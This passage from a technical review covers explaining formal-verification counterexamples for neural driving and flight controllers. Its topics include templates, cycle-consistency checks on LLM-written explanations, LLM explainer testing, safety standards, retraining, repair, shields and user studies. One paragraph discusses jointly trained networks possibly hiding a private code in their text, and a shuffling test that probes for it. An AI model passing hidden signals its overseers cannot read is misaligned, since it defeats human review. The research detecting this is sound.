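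The tree above also understates the risk, because the box covers only 48% of the failures. For a safety case, the engineer could replace the two bottom events with the broader rule "closing speed above 15 m/s and the car must brake", which has a probability of about 15%.

### Filling in a sentence template

Text is the review's suggestion for readers without training in formal methods, and templates are the simplest way to produce it. One robotics project used the pattern "The robot <<action>> when <<proposition>>", and its tool filled in the action and the violated conditions from the counterexample. Moreira and Campos (2024), in *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples*, describe a more general system, which they demonstrate on a washing machine. Its requirement is that either the error code is 0 or the machine is in its error state:

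AG (error = 0 | state = errorState)

Here AG means "in every state of every possible run". The counterexample has three states. The machine starts normally, then detects too much laundry, enters the error state and sets the error code to 4. In the last state, someone has removed enough laundry and the machine begins to check its door, but the error code is still 4.

The tool produces its text in three steps:

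1. It compares the requirement with a library of patterns, such as "always A or B", and takes the first one that matches.
2. It fills the gaps in the matching template with states and values from the trace.
3. It replaces formal expressions with phrases that somebody has written for this machine, so that "error = 0" becomes a statement that no error is occurring.

The finished text gives the rule and adds that neither condition holds in state 31.3, where the error code is 4 and the machine's state is "beginDoorCheck". The text is correct and anyone can read it, but it leaves out the overload in the previous state, so the reader does not learn the cause, which is that the machine failed to clear the code after someone removed the excess laundry. When no pattern matches, the user gets no explanation. Moreira and Campos had not yet tested their explanations on users.

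A template works for the braking controller because the controller's inputs have names and its requirement is a simple inequality. The requirement and the counterexample are enough to fill in the first two sentences below. The others use values from the analyses in earlier sections.

| Sentence | Source of the values |
|---|---|
| The car must brake whenever the obstacle is *2 seconds* away or less. | Requirement |
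| At a closing speed of *18 m/s* and a gap of *24 m*, it did not brake. | Counterexample |
| The *lane offset* made no difference. | Minimal explanation |
| At the same gap, the car does brake at *16.5 m/s*. | Nearest contrast |
| At *18 m/s*, it fails at every gap over *18 m* and up to *36 m*. | Rule for the failures |

A verifier can prove every statement in this table about the controller, so the text is faithful as long as the template is correct. If the controller uses a camera, the same approach works only when a simulator or camera model provides named variables such as the sun's altitude, because no template can turn 181 pixel values into a readable sentence.

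The main drawback of templates is that someone has to write one for each kind of result. A crash after several decisions, a single failure to brake, and a failure that depends on the order of events all need different sentences.

### Checking a language model's text by reversing it

A language model can write about any kind of result without a template, but it may also invent facts. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) checks for this by working backwards from the text to the certificate, which is the formal proof or counterexample behind a verification result. If the text is faithful, it should be possible to rebuild the certificate from it without errors.

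Their system has three parts. A small neural network turns the certificate into English and can copy the names of states directly from it, which prevents most misspelt or invented names. A second network sees only the English text and rebuilds the certificate. An ordinary program then compares the original certificate C with the rebuilt one C′. If F(C) is the set of facts in C, it calculates

soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|
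completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|.

Soundness is the share of rebuilt facts that are correct, and completeness is the share of original facts that appear among the rebuilt ones. An explanation passes if its soundness is 100% and fails otherwise.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the system on 420 certificates about financial compliance procedures, such as checking a customer's identity. For comparison, they prompted two models from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5.3) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). They tried all 16 pairings of a writer with a rebuilder.

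| Method | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Small network, one fixed setting | 61.7% |
| Best pair of prompted models | 76.1% |
| Small network, best setting for each type of certificate | 78.6% |
| Small network, choosing among 37 settings | 90.0% |

The headline comparison of 90.0% against 76.1% isn't quite even, because the prompted models had one attempt each. For about half the types of certificate or more, depending on how the types divide, the small network could make many attempts, and the system kept the most complete text. With a single fixed setting, the small network did worse than the best prompted pair. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the gap may have changed. The result does show the value of an automatic check that takes little compute, since a system can then produce many explanations and keep a good one.

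Two networks trained together could in principle develop a private code, with the second rebuilding the certificate from signals hidden in text that is useless to people. To test this, the researchers shuffled the words before the second network read them. The pass rate with one fixed setting fell from 61.7% to 6.2%, and with random words it fell to zero. The second network therefore seems to rely on the meaning of the text. It also makes mistakes, and rejected 3.6% of explanations known to be correct.

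The system would need considerable changes to explain a neural controller's failures. Its vocabulary consists of 207 state names and a few hundred English words, and its training texts came from 48 templates. On certificates with a template it had not seen in training, its pass rate fell to 82.4%. The researchers also excluded one kind of certificate because the network could not reliably copy counts into the text, whereas a braking counterexample consists almost entirely of numbers. Of the 42 explanations that failed, 20 had the right names in the wrong roles. The equivalent mistake in the braking example would be a closing speed of 24 m/s and a gap of 18 m, which an engineer could easily miss.

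### Omissions and wrong emphasis

Rebuilding the certificate catches invented facts, but an explanation can pass the check and still mislead. Suppose the certificate for the braking failure contains four facts: the speed, the gap, the lane offset and the missing brake command. Consider three possible explanations:

- "The car did not brake while it was 0.3 m from the middle of the lane." Both facts are correct, so soundness is 100%. Completeness is 50%, and the missing half contains the two inputs that mattered.
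- "Because it was 0.3 m off-centre, the car did not brake at 18 m/s with a gap of 24 m." This text contains all four facts and scores 100% on both measures. The cause it gives is wrong, but the certificate has no entry for causes, so the program has nothing to compare it with.
- "The car does not brake for close obstacles at speeds above 15 m/s." This is a claim about many situations, and a certificate for one of them cannot confirm or refute it.

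Rodriguez and colleagues treat completeness as an editing decision, because listing every state in a long run can make the text harder to follow. This is reasonable for a ten-step compliance procedure, but in a hazard analysis the first explanation above could lead an engineer to investigate the lane-keeping system.

The analyses from earlier sections can fix most of these shortcomings. Completeness should count only the facts in the minimal explanation, here the speed and the gap, so the first text would score zero. The certificate can also include the causes. The program would then reject the second text, because the certificate rebuilt from it would list the lane offset as the cause instead of the speed and the gap. For general claims like the third, the network verifier can search for an exception, and it would find one at 16 m/s and a 20 m gap, where the car does brake.

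Emphasis is harder to check. A text can contain every relevant fact and no false ones, yet misplace the emphasis by opening with the lane offset and mentioning the speed only at the end. Comparing facts will not detect this, so we have to test what readers remember. Until that is done, it seems safest to have a template state the numbers and causes, and to use a language model only for connecting sentences or answering follow-up questions.

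### Examining the language model itself

A language model that answers follow-up questions needs an accurate representation of how the system behaves. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests this by using a model checker to generate questions and grade the answers. Gross and Spieker gave language models a description of a small environment and a state within it, and asked questions such as which action is best, which is worst, how likely success is, or which of two states is safer. The model checker had calculated the exact probability of reaching the goal for each state and action, so every answer was clearly right or wrong.

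The test covered ten types of question and seven environments, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle and a dam whose water level must stay within limits. It favoured difficult questions, such as comparisons between two states that are almost equally safe.

| Answers from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, a reasoning model | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random guessing | 51% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |

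The smallest model did worse than guessing only on these difficult questions. On randomly selected ones it scored 55%, about the same as guessing. The best model, Qwen3.5, also varied widely around its average, scoring 99% on the river crossing but 59% on a scheduling task. For the dam, the task most similar to a physical controller, it picked the safer of two states only 45% of the time, no better than guessing. Since these were close comparisons, the result doesn't mean that the model would miss an obvious danger, but an engineer should not rely on it to judge a narrow safety margin.

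The exam covers facts about the environment and the best possible behaviour in it. Gross and Spieker regard passing it as necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanations. In the braking example, a language model could correctly answer that the car should brake at 18 m/s and 24 m, then invent a reason why the controller did not. General knowledge of traffic might make the invented reason more convincing.

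For a neural controller, the questions should therefore be about the controller itself. A tool could present questions such as whether the car would have braked at 16 m/s with the same gap (yes) or whether another lane offset would have changed the decision (no), and a network verifier could supply the correct answers. This would also work for continuous inputs, as long as the questions concern single decisions and the network is small enough to verify.

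### What standards ask engineers to record

Kaleeswaran and colleagues note that the methods ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 call for include the hazard and operability study, as well as fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take each function or signal and consider what happens if it is missing, too large, too late and so on. The braking failure would appear as a late brake command. In a failure mode and effects analysis, it would be an entry for the neural controller, with the range of speeds and gaps as the condition and a possible collision as the effect. The entry also needs to record whether anything would detect the failure. The network gives no warning, but a separate monitor could compare the speed and gap with the two-second rule.

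SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. The two organisations planned to publish the standard in June 2026. It starts from the problem that engineers can't trace a trained model's inner design back to individual functional requirements, as they can with conventional source code. The draft still requires a functional hazard assessment, and it adds requirements for data, performance and the training process. The first edition covers machine learning only up to level C on aviation's software scale, which runs from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety.

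Under the draft, developers may deploy a model with known defects if these are recorded as Open Problem Reports. An explained counterexample seems well suited to such a report. A reviewer could assess very little from "The network fails at (18, 24, 0.3)", but given the range of affected speeds and gaps, its likelihood and the possible consequences, they could judge whether the aircraft, or in this case the car, is safe enough. The draft also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error, so the likelihood is particularly important.

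A rule such as "fails only above 15 m/s" is useful because engineers can compare it directly with the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes this domain. EASA has also proposed its own detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these cover assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply first to systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

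Many neural controllers fall outside the first versions of these rules. Developers often train controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from trial and error instead of labelled examples. The first edition of the SAE and EUROCAE standard covers only supervised learning, and EASA's proposal leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension. EUROCAE aims to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what its standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

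## Tracing the failure to something that can be corrected

Groce, Kroening and Lerda traced the failure of a collision-avoidance program to a single wrong comparison in the code. Explaining a neural controller's failure does not identify a single faulty line of code. Even when the hazard analysis records the exact conditions for the failure, an engineer still has to decide whether to change the training data, the simulator that produced them, the requirement, the weights, or the system around the network.

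### Why a network has no faulty line

A conventional program's source code determines its decisions, so someone who finds a wrong decision can look for the lines responsible. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains that a neural network's decisions depend on its structure, the training settings, the training data and the software that did the training. Chance also affects them, since training twice with identical settings can produce slightly different networks.

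The braking controller has this problem even though its formula is short enough to read. The score is 2v − d − 6·ReLU(v − 15), and any one of three changes would remove every violation:

- Change the 6 to 0.
- Change the 15 to 20, so that the last term stays at zero for all permitted speeds.
- Add 30 to the score.

The first two changes produce the same behaviour up to 20 m/s, but with the second the fault returns at 25 m/s. The third makes a car at 10 m/s brake for an obstacle 50 m away, which it would take five seconds to reach. The formula doesn't show why training produced the 6. The training data may have contained too few fast approaches, the developers may have rewarded smooth driving too strongly, or the 6 may have arisen by chance. An engineer who changes the weight without knowing the reason may well see the fault return the next time somebody trains the network.

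Researchers have nevertheless tried to locate faults inside networks. *DeepFault* (2019) finds the neurons most associated with wrong outputs and generates new inputs that activate them. In the braking example, it would correctly pick the only ReLU. But that ReLU is also active at 16 m/s and 20 m, where the car brakes as it should, and in a larger network most neurons contribute to many correct decisions. *Prophecy* (2025) infers rules under which a pattern of active neurons implies a property of the output. A repair tool called NNrepair uses such rules to specify correct behaviour, then uses a solver to search for a repair that satisfies them.

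Other tools look for mistakes in how developers set up the training, such as an unsuitable learning rate or activation function. This is difficult partly because, as *DeepLocalize* (2021) points out, a wrong answer doesn't necessarily indicate a bug, since no network is right about everything. Humbatova and colleagues tested four such tools on real and artificial faults. Judged against the one known repair for each fault, the best average results were only 31% of the faults found and 23% of the reported faults correct. The researchers then searched for other repairs that worked at least as well, training each candidate ten times to average out chance. When they accepted these too, the best tool found 61% of the faults, and 41% of its reports were correct.

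Even at the higher figures, the tools don't help much with a safety violation, because they mainly detect networks that learn badly overall. A controller that is dangerous only in certain situations may have trained smoothly and scored well in every test.

### The highway controller

The highway controller in Prebet and colleagues' study had such a blind spot. The task came from the ABZ 2025 conference, whose organisers supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and several trained controllers. A car drives in a single lane and must not hit the car in front. At each decision, the network makes the car brake, hold its speed or accelerate. Prebet and colleagues proved a control envelope for the written specification and derived the verifier's query from it.

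Prebet and colleagues found the first fault by inspecting the supplied controllers by hand, before verifying anything. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in these controllers it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and separate software then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. If a controller chose "brake" when the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the target fell to 15 m/s and the car sped up. They trained a new network whose actions matched the specification.

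The verifier took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 counterexample regions for this network, each with a representative input. Simulations based on these inputs produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. The network's car could have avoided all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic by braking.

To find out why the network had not learned to brake in time, the researchers examined the simulator and came up with three reasons:

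- The simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers originally developed to study traffic congestion. These cars rarely brake hard, so the network hardly ever had to react to an emergency stop.
- During training, the network's own car always had full braking power, although the specification allows for less.
- Training runs probably started from a narrow range of situations, because the verifier found many permitted starting states that led to crashes even in ordinary traffic.

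The researchers then trained a second network under harsher conditions. In each control round, a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the runs started in states that satisfied the safety proof's invariant. The second network was smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, and could train for up to 40,000 steps instead of 20,000. To simplify the task, they also assumed that the brakes it controlled always delivered the same force.

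| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car | 996 | 0 |
| Time to list all counterexample regions | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Without the verifier, the second network would have looked like a success. A thousand runs without a crash suggest a crash rate below about 0.3%, but only for starting situations drawn the same way as those in the test. The verifier searched all permitted situations for ones where the network fails and found thousands.

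The table doesn't show that the second network is worse than the first. The first query covered two cars and the second up to five, the assumption about the brakes changed, and a counterexample region can be large or tiny. A fair comparison would run the same query on both networks and measure how much of the state space each network's counterexample regions fill.

In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking front car, the car controlled by the second network crashed even when the researchers made it perform an emergency stop, which should have kept it safe according to their proof. The cause was the simulator's time step. A simulator that moves a car forward at the speed it had at the *start* of each step makes a braking car travel slightly too far. In the braking example, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 18 m/s needs 20.25 m to stop. With 10 steps per second, the simulated car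 needs about 21.2 m, so it would hit an obstacle 21 m away. With 100 steps per second, it needs 20.3 m and stops in time. Finer steps also removed the crashes during emergency stops in the highway case. However, in almost all of these cases the car still crashed when the network was in control, so the network's decisions were wrong.

### What the verifier found and what people found

The verifier produced the regions and their representative inputs but no information about the cause. The theorem prover showed that braking is safe in these states, which made it possible to attribute a crash to the network and later exposed the simulator's time-step error. The actual crashes came from simulation.

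People did everything else. They read the simulator's configuration, noticed how its traffic behaved, linked that to the crashes and designed the new training. They also decided that the specification was right and the simulator wrong. Prebet and colleagues acknowledge that this was a judgment, and that in other projects the model may be at fault or the documentation may be missing.

Their diagnosis is plausible, but the retraining is a weak test of it. Crashes in the braking test fell from 99.6% to zero after the researchers changed the traffic, the starting states, the size of the network, the length of training and the brakes. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement. A better test would apply the counterfactual idea to the training itself, by changing only how often cars brake hard and training several networks from different random starting weights. If the failure disappears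 in all of them, the rare braking was probably responsible, but if it disappears in only some, chance is a likelier explanation.

A short description of the regions could have made the search quicker. No engineer can see a pattern in 14,917 polytopes, but with a rule such as "the front car is much slower and less than 30 m away", engineers could easily count how often that situation occurred in training, if the developers have kept the records. A count near zero would suggest a problem with the simulator or the data. If the situation occurred thousands of times and the network still failed, it would be better to check the reward or the network's size.

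### Retraining on the counterexamples

Counterexample-guided retraining replaces this detective work with a loop. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, used it to train a controller that docks one spacecraft with another without exceeding a speed limit. Alongside the controller π, they train a certificate, a second network V that assigns a number to every state. The number must be

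- at most β in every starting state,
- at least α in every unsafe state, where α is greater than β, and
- lower after every step until the goal, so that V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε whenever V(x) ≤ β.

Here f gives the state that follows x, and ε is a small positive constant. If all three conditions hold, the spacecraft can never reach an unsafe state, because its number starts low and only falls. It must also reach the goal eventually, because the number can't fall forever.

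The loop has three steps:

1. Train the controller and the certificate together until no training point violates the conditions.
2. Ask the verifier for a state that does. If it proves that there is none, stop.
3. Sample points near that state, add them to the training data and return to step 1.

Sampling several nearby points is meant to change the networks' behaviour in the whole neighbourhood, so that they don't just memorise a single point.

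With the standard certificate, only one trial succeeded within the 12-hour limit. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the certificate's values for goal and unsafe states in advance, which left less to learn. For starting positions up to 2 m from the target in each direction, all five trials succeeded, in about two hours and 3 to 10 rounds. At 3 m, two of five succeeded, and at 4 m none did. They also used a chain of controllers, each of which brings the spacecraft to a region where the next can take over. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 m away in all five trials, and took just under eight hours on average. The docking controller in the 2026 competition is still unproved, but tools there have to verify the controller they are given and can't retrain it.

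Each counterexample the verifier returns in this loop is a state where the *certificate* breaks a condition, but the spacecraft may be safe there. Retraining can remove such a counterexample by changing only V, so an engineer can infer little from the number of rounds about how many mistakes the controller made.

The loop may also never end. Suppose that retraining can change only the coefficient 6 in the braking score, and that it changes it just enough for the car to brake at each new counterexample. At 18 m/s, the car brakes at 18 m but should brake at 36 m. If the verifier returns the point halfway between, 27 m, a coefficient of 3 is enough. The car now brakes at 27 m, the verifier returns 31.5 m, and the coefficient falls to 1.5. It halves in every round and never reaches zero, so there is always another violation. Two things would prevent this:

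- The verifier could return the worst violation, at 20 m/s and 40 m, which only a coefficient of zero or less can fix.
- Training could demand a margin. If the score at each counterexample has to be at least 1, the coefficient drops below zero after four rounds.

Mandal and colleagues build small margins of this kind into their training. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that the loop always terminates for some simpler models and that it does not always terminate in a more general setting. It leaves the question open for neural networks in general.

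Even when the loop ends with a proof, that proof is only as reliable as the equations it uses. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, run a similar loop for systems with unknown equations. They first estimate the equations from measurements, choosing terms from a list of candidates, and can allow for disturbances in the data. If the list lacks a term needed to describe the real system, the loop can remove every counterexample and still prove stability for the wrong system.

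### Repairing part of the controller

Retraining can also damage previously correct behaviour. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that guarantees correct outputs for every listed point or polytope, and measures two side effects separately. Generalisation is the improvement on similar inputs that were not listed, and drawdown is the loss of accuracy on dissimilar ones. Adding 30 to the braking score repairs every violation but has a large drawdown, since the car also brakes for distant obstacles. Repairing only the point at 18 m/s and 24 m generalises poorly. A coefficient of 4 would be enough for that point, but the car would still fail to brake at 30 m.

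For a controller, the decision that needs repair may also come well before the crash. In the earlier trace with one decision per second, the car is 6 m from the obstacle at its last decision. It brakes but still crashes. Blocking unsafe actions at that point would not help because no safe action is left.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that works backwards from such a state. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one action per cell. The verifier computes which states the system can reach, step by step, until some of them lead to a violation. ReachECO then tries other actions for these states. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Once it has found a way to avoid each failure, a solver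 chooses actions that satisfy all the resulting constraints together and tries to stay close to the original controller.

In the braking trace, ReachECO would find no correction at 6 m, go back to 24 m, and make the car brake there. This would prevent the crash but wouldn't enforce the two-second rule in general. Like the closest passing run, the search may find only the last chance to prevent the crash, which can come after the rule first requires braking. Engineers who want a larger safety margin have to include it in the requirement.

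Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with other methods on a cruise control task in which the car must not hit the one ahead. The first four methods in the table were given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, while the last two were given only the definition of a collision.

| Method | Time | Behaviour changed | Proved safe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | 2 s | 8.2% | yes |
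| Retraining the same kind of controller | 25 s | 96.9% | yes |
| Retraining a ReLU network | 1,760 s | 47.8% | yes |
| Adding a patch to a ReLU network | 88 s | 1.2% | verifier could not check it |
| ReachECO, collisions only | 19 s | 12.6% | yes |
| Further training, collisions only | 47 s | 41.4% | no |

The patched ReLU network changed least, partly because it was safer to begin with. Retraining changed far more than was needed to fix the failures. With further training alone, performance fell sharply in some runs, and no controller became completely safe in tests. ReachECO's advantage depends on a controller that runs as a digital circuit and accepts exact local patches. Its search also takes much more computation when a mistake lies many steps before the crash. The test systems have few variables.

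A local repair can be a kind of explanation. In the cruise control, the repair mostly changed cells along the border beyond which a collision is unavoidable. An engineer who sees this on a chart of distance against speed can tell that the controller was braking too late rather than, for example, misjudging distant cars. After retraining that changes 97% of the behaviour, an engineer can't tell from a chart of the changes what was wrong.

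For a small simulated car, the verifier found a possible violation after three steps, although the original controller had completed 1,000 random runs without one. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether the repaired states are rare but real failures or a product of the verifier's loose bounds. This makes no difference to the repair, but an engineer who explained the violation in the hazard analysis might be describing a failure that doesn't exist.

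### Safeguards around an unrepaired network

Engineers can also leave the network as it is and check each action before the car carries it out. Prebet and colleagues tried this on their first network in two ways, both using the formula from the control envelope. A monitor replaces a forbidden action with braking. A shield chooses the permitted action that the network rates highest. In 1,000 runs with a braking front car, crashes fell from 99.6% to zero with either safeguard. The average reward, the score for good driving, rose from 5.4 to 16.5. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, by another team, describes a shield for the same highway task. It runs a model checker while the car is driving, and each search is short because it only has to reach as far as the next check.

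*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem et al., 2025) describes how to compute a shield for a finite model. The computation starts with the set of unsafe states and works backwards, adding every state from which the environment can force the system into the set. The shield then permits only actions that keep the system out of this set. It guarantees safety without any knowledge of the network, but only relative to the model. If the model omits something relevant to safety, the shield can't protect against it.

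A shield can be as hard to understand as the network. It is often a table with thousands of states and the permitted actions for each. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this table into small decision trees that a user can consult one after another. In their example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the user asks why the car may not keep its speed:

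- One tree classifies the situation as critical, because the distance is between 3 and 10 m.
- Another shows that only braking is allowed, because the distance is below 5 m.
- A final tree follows the consequences. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5, and from there even braking ends in a collision within two steps.

This explains why an action was dangerous, which is often what a safety engineer most needs to know, and it requires no access to the network. But it doesn't help with retraining, because it doesn't explain why the network chose that action.

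### Whether a working fix makes the explanation unnecessary

An engineer might reasonably ask what an explanation would add if retraining, a patch or a shield removes the violation. The highway case partly supports this doubt. Finding the cause took a lot of expert work, and the network trained on the basis of that diagnosis still failed verification. The shield needed no diagnosis and eliminated the crashes in testing.

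But the shield worked only because the researchers had already discovered what "brake" meant in the simulator. With the supplied controllers, a monitor could have replaced a dangerous action with "brake", and the car would have accelerated. The shield also had to be adapted because it normally acts only while the traffic behaves as in the model, and the simulator deviated from the model so often that the shield would have been off in most situations. The researchers relaxed this condition, and then had to relax the speed limits because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. Someone who had installed the shield without investigating might have believed it was active when it wasn't.

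A wrong requirement is even easier to miss, because the verifier reports success. If engineers set the coefficient in the braking score to zero, the verifier proves that the car always obeys the two-second rule. Yet the car from the earlier example that makes its decisions at 55, 37 and 19 m obeys the rule and still crashes. Retraining on counterexamples to the rule can't reveal this problem, because the crash doesn't violate the rule.

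Whether a fix is enough therefore depends on where the fault lies. If the engineers have checked the requirement and the simulator independently, and only the network is wrong, a verified patch may be all they need. But they can't know this in advance, so skipping the explanation altogether seems unwise. A reasonable compromise is to install a safeguard first, to protect people during the investigation, and to record every intervention. In the braking example, suppose an override enforces the two-second rule above 15 m/s. If all speeds and gaps were equally likely, it would have to correct the network in about 43% of the cases above that speed in which the rule requires braking. A rate that high indicates a systematic fault that somebody should explain. After a successful repair the rate should be zero. If it later rises, the engineers can check what has changed, such as the gap sensor, the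 software or the traffic.

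## Testing whether engineers understand the explanation

The researchers who traced the highway controller's crashes to its simulator knew the verifier, the proof and the simulator well. A safety engineer usually doesn't, and has to rely on the explanation. Even if every sentence in the explanation is true, an engineer who misreads it may choose the wrong repair. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens, but the review by Kaleeswaran and colleagues found just six publications with a user study, compared with 85 that tried their method on example cases and 55 that measured its speed or efficiency.

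### The Bosch study

The most relevant evidence comes from a study Kaleeswaran and colleagues ran at Bosch, which combined a survey with an experiment. It concerns systems that engineers divide into components, each with its own formal specification. A model checker tests whether the components' specifications together guarantee the specification of the whole system. If they don't, the specifications are inconsistent, and the counterexample is a run in which every component meets its specification but the system violates its own.

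All 41 engineers in the survey had some experience with formal methods, though about half had less than two years. Eleven were safety managers or safety engineers. Formal notation was hard for 44% of respondents and easy for 34%. Finding the inconsistent specifications was hard for 73%, and understanding the inconsistency itself was hard for the same share. Even among the 11 who rated themselves experts, seven found inconsistencies hard to understand.

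Thirteen of these engineers took part in the experiment. In the first session, they worked on the airbag system described earlier, using the violated formula and NuSMV's trace. Within fifteen days, they watched a video about the researchers' explanation method and then worked on an electronic power steering system, a real Bosch product with a primary and a secondary channel. This time they received an explanation that identified the conflicting specifications and their components in structured English, highlighted the faulty state in the trace, and showed that the primary channel was passive in that state when it should have been in charge.

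| Out of 13 engineers | Raw output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Found the result easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Named all the inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the right reason | 4 | 11 |
| Named the right fix | 4 | 9 |
| Said what the system should have done instead | 4 | 7 |
| Felt confident that they understood the inconsistency | 6 | 13 |

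The row about the fix is the most convincing because the explanation doesn't suggest a repair. It does print the inconsistent specifications, so engineers can identify those mostly by reading. Two engineers remarked that finding a repair was still hard.

With 13 people, chance could account for some of the improvement. A rise from four correct fixes to nine means at least five engineers did better in the second session. If the sessions were equally hard and the explanation had no effect, anyone whose result changed would be as likely to do worse as better. The probability that five out of five change in the same direction is 1 in 16, or about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. This is the best case for the explanation, because it assumes nobody did worse. The evidence of improvement on the reason is stronger, since at least seven engineers improved and the same calculation gives 1 in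 64.

Two features of the experiment worked against the explanation. The engineers used it on the steering system, which seven of them found difficult, and used the raw output on the airbag system, which 11 found not difficult. The researchers had also highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output, which NuSMV doesn't do. On the other hand, by the second session the engineers had practised on the airbag system and watched a video about the method, and they knew that the researchers had developed it. A control group that used raw output both times would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2021) explain in *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* that adding a control group would have required 30 to 40 people who knew formal methods and model checkers, which they considered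 ambitious for one company.

The results may not carry over to neural controllers and their users. Every participant knew some formal methods, and the variables were discrete and had names that pointed to a component. The tasks also covered only three of the four tests of intelligibility. Participants had to say what failed, why, and what to change, but not when the failure would happen again.

Engineers may also like an explanation without wanting to use the method. When asked whether they would use it in their own projects, four engineers were positive, five were negative and four had no opinion. Most of those who objected said the method didn't fit their current tools and processes.

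### Shorter counterexamples

Many methods try to make a counterexample clearer by shortening it. Barbon, Leroy and Salaün (2019), in *Debugging of Behavioural Models with CLEAR*, present a tool that removes the parts irrelevant to the bug. *Counterexample Simplification for Liveness Property Violation* describes a way to decide what to keep by looking for states where one possible step leads to a correct part of the model and another to an incorrect part, since the choice made there may cause the violation. The braking trace has such a state at a gap of 24 m, where braking prevents the crash and not braking makes it unavoidable.

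Barbon's group also ran a user study in which 17 developers analysed an original and a minimised counterexample, according to a review by Kaleeswaran and colleagues. The developers spent more time on the original, but a longer text usually takes longer to read, and the time spent doesn't show whether they understood the bug.

*User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research (2016)* reports less favourable results from crowd-sourced experiments in which people reasoned about logical specifications. Minimal counterexamples helped in some cases and did harm in others. One possible reason is that readers can't tell whether a missing detail was irrelevant or unknown. If a tool deletes the lane offset from the braking counterexample, an engineer might still wonder whether the car was off-centre. Adding the sentence "The lane offset made no difference" would make the explanation longer, but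 it may also make it clearer.

### Judging rules in temporal logic

Some explanations are formulas in temporal logic. Lee and colleagues use them to describe near mid-air collisions, and Corso and Kochenderfer use them to describe car crashes. Researchers often call such formulas interpretable. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on people.

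They then tested it themselves with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants saw starting positions in a grid game in which blue robots must fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents. For each position, a formula in signal temporal logic restricted how the blue robots could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey the formula.

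On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and when a formula allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many of them looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A safety engineer who did the same would approve a controller after seeing one case in which it worked.

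Siu and colleagues showed participants some of the formulas in raw form, some as English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. English text removes the unfamiliar symbols, but readers still have to work out which runs a sentence covers.

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results by having people draw example paths. Participants had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a specification before accepting it, or one losing path that obeyed it before rejecting it. In one group, a program also told them whether each path obeyed the specification. A control group answered without drawing. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50%.

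| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% |

The differences are not significant. But after exclusions, the comparison covered only about 15 people per group, so it could easily have missed a benefit smaller than 15 points.

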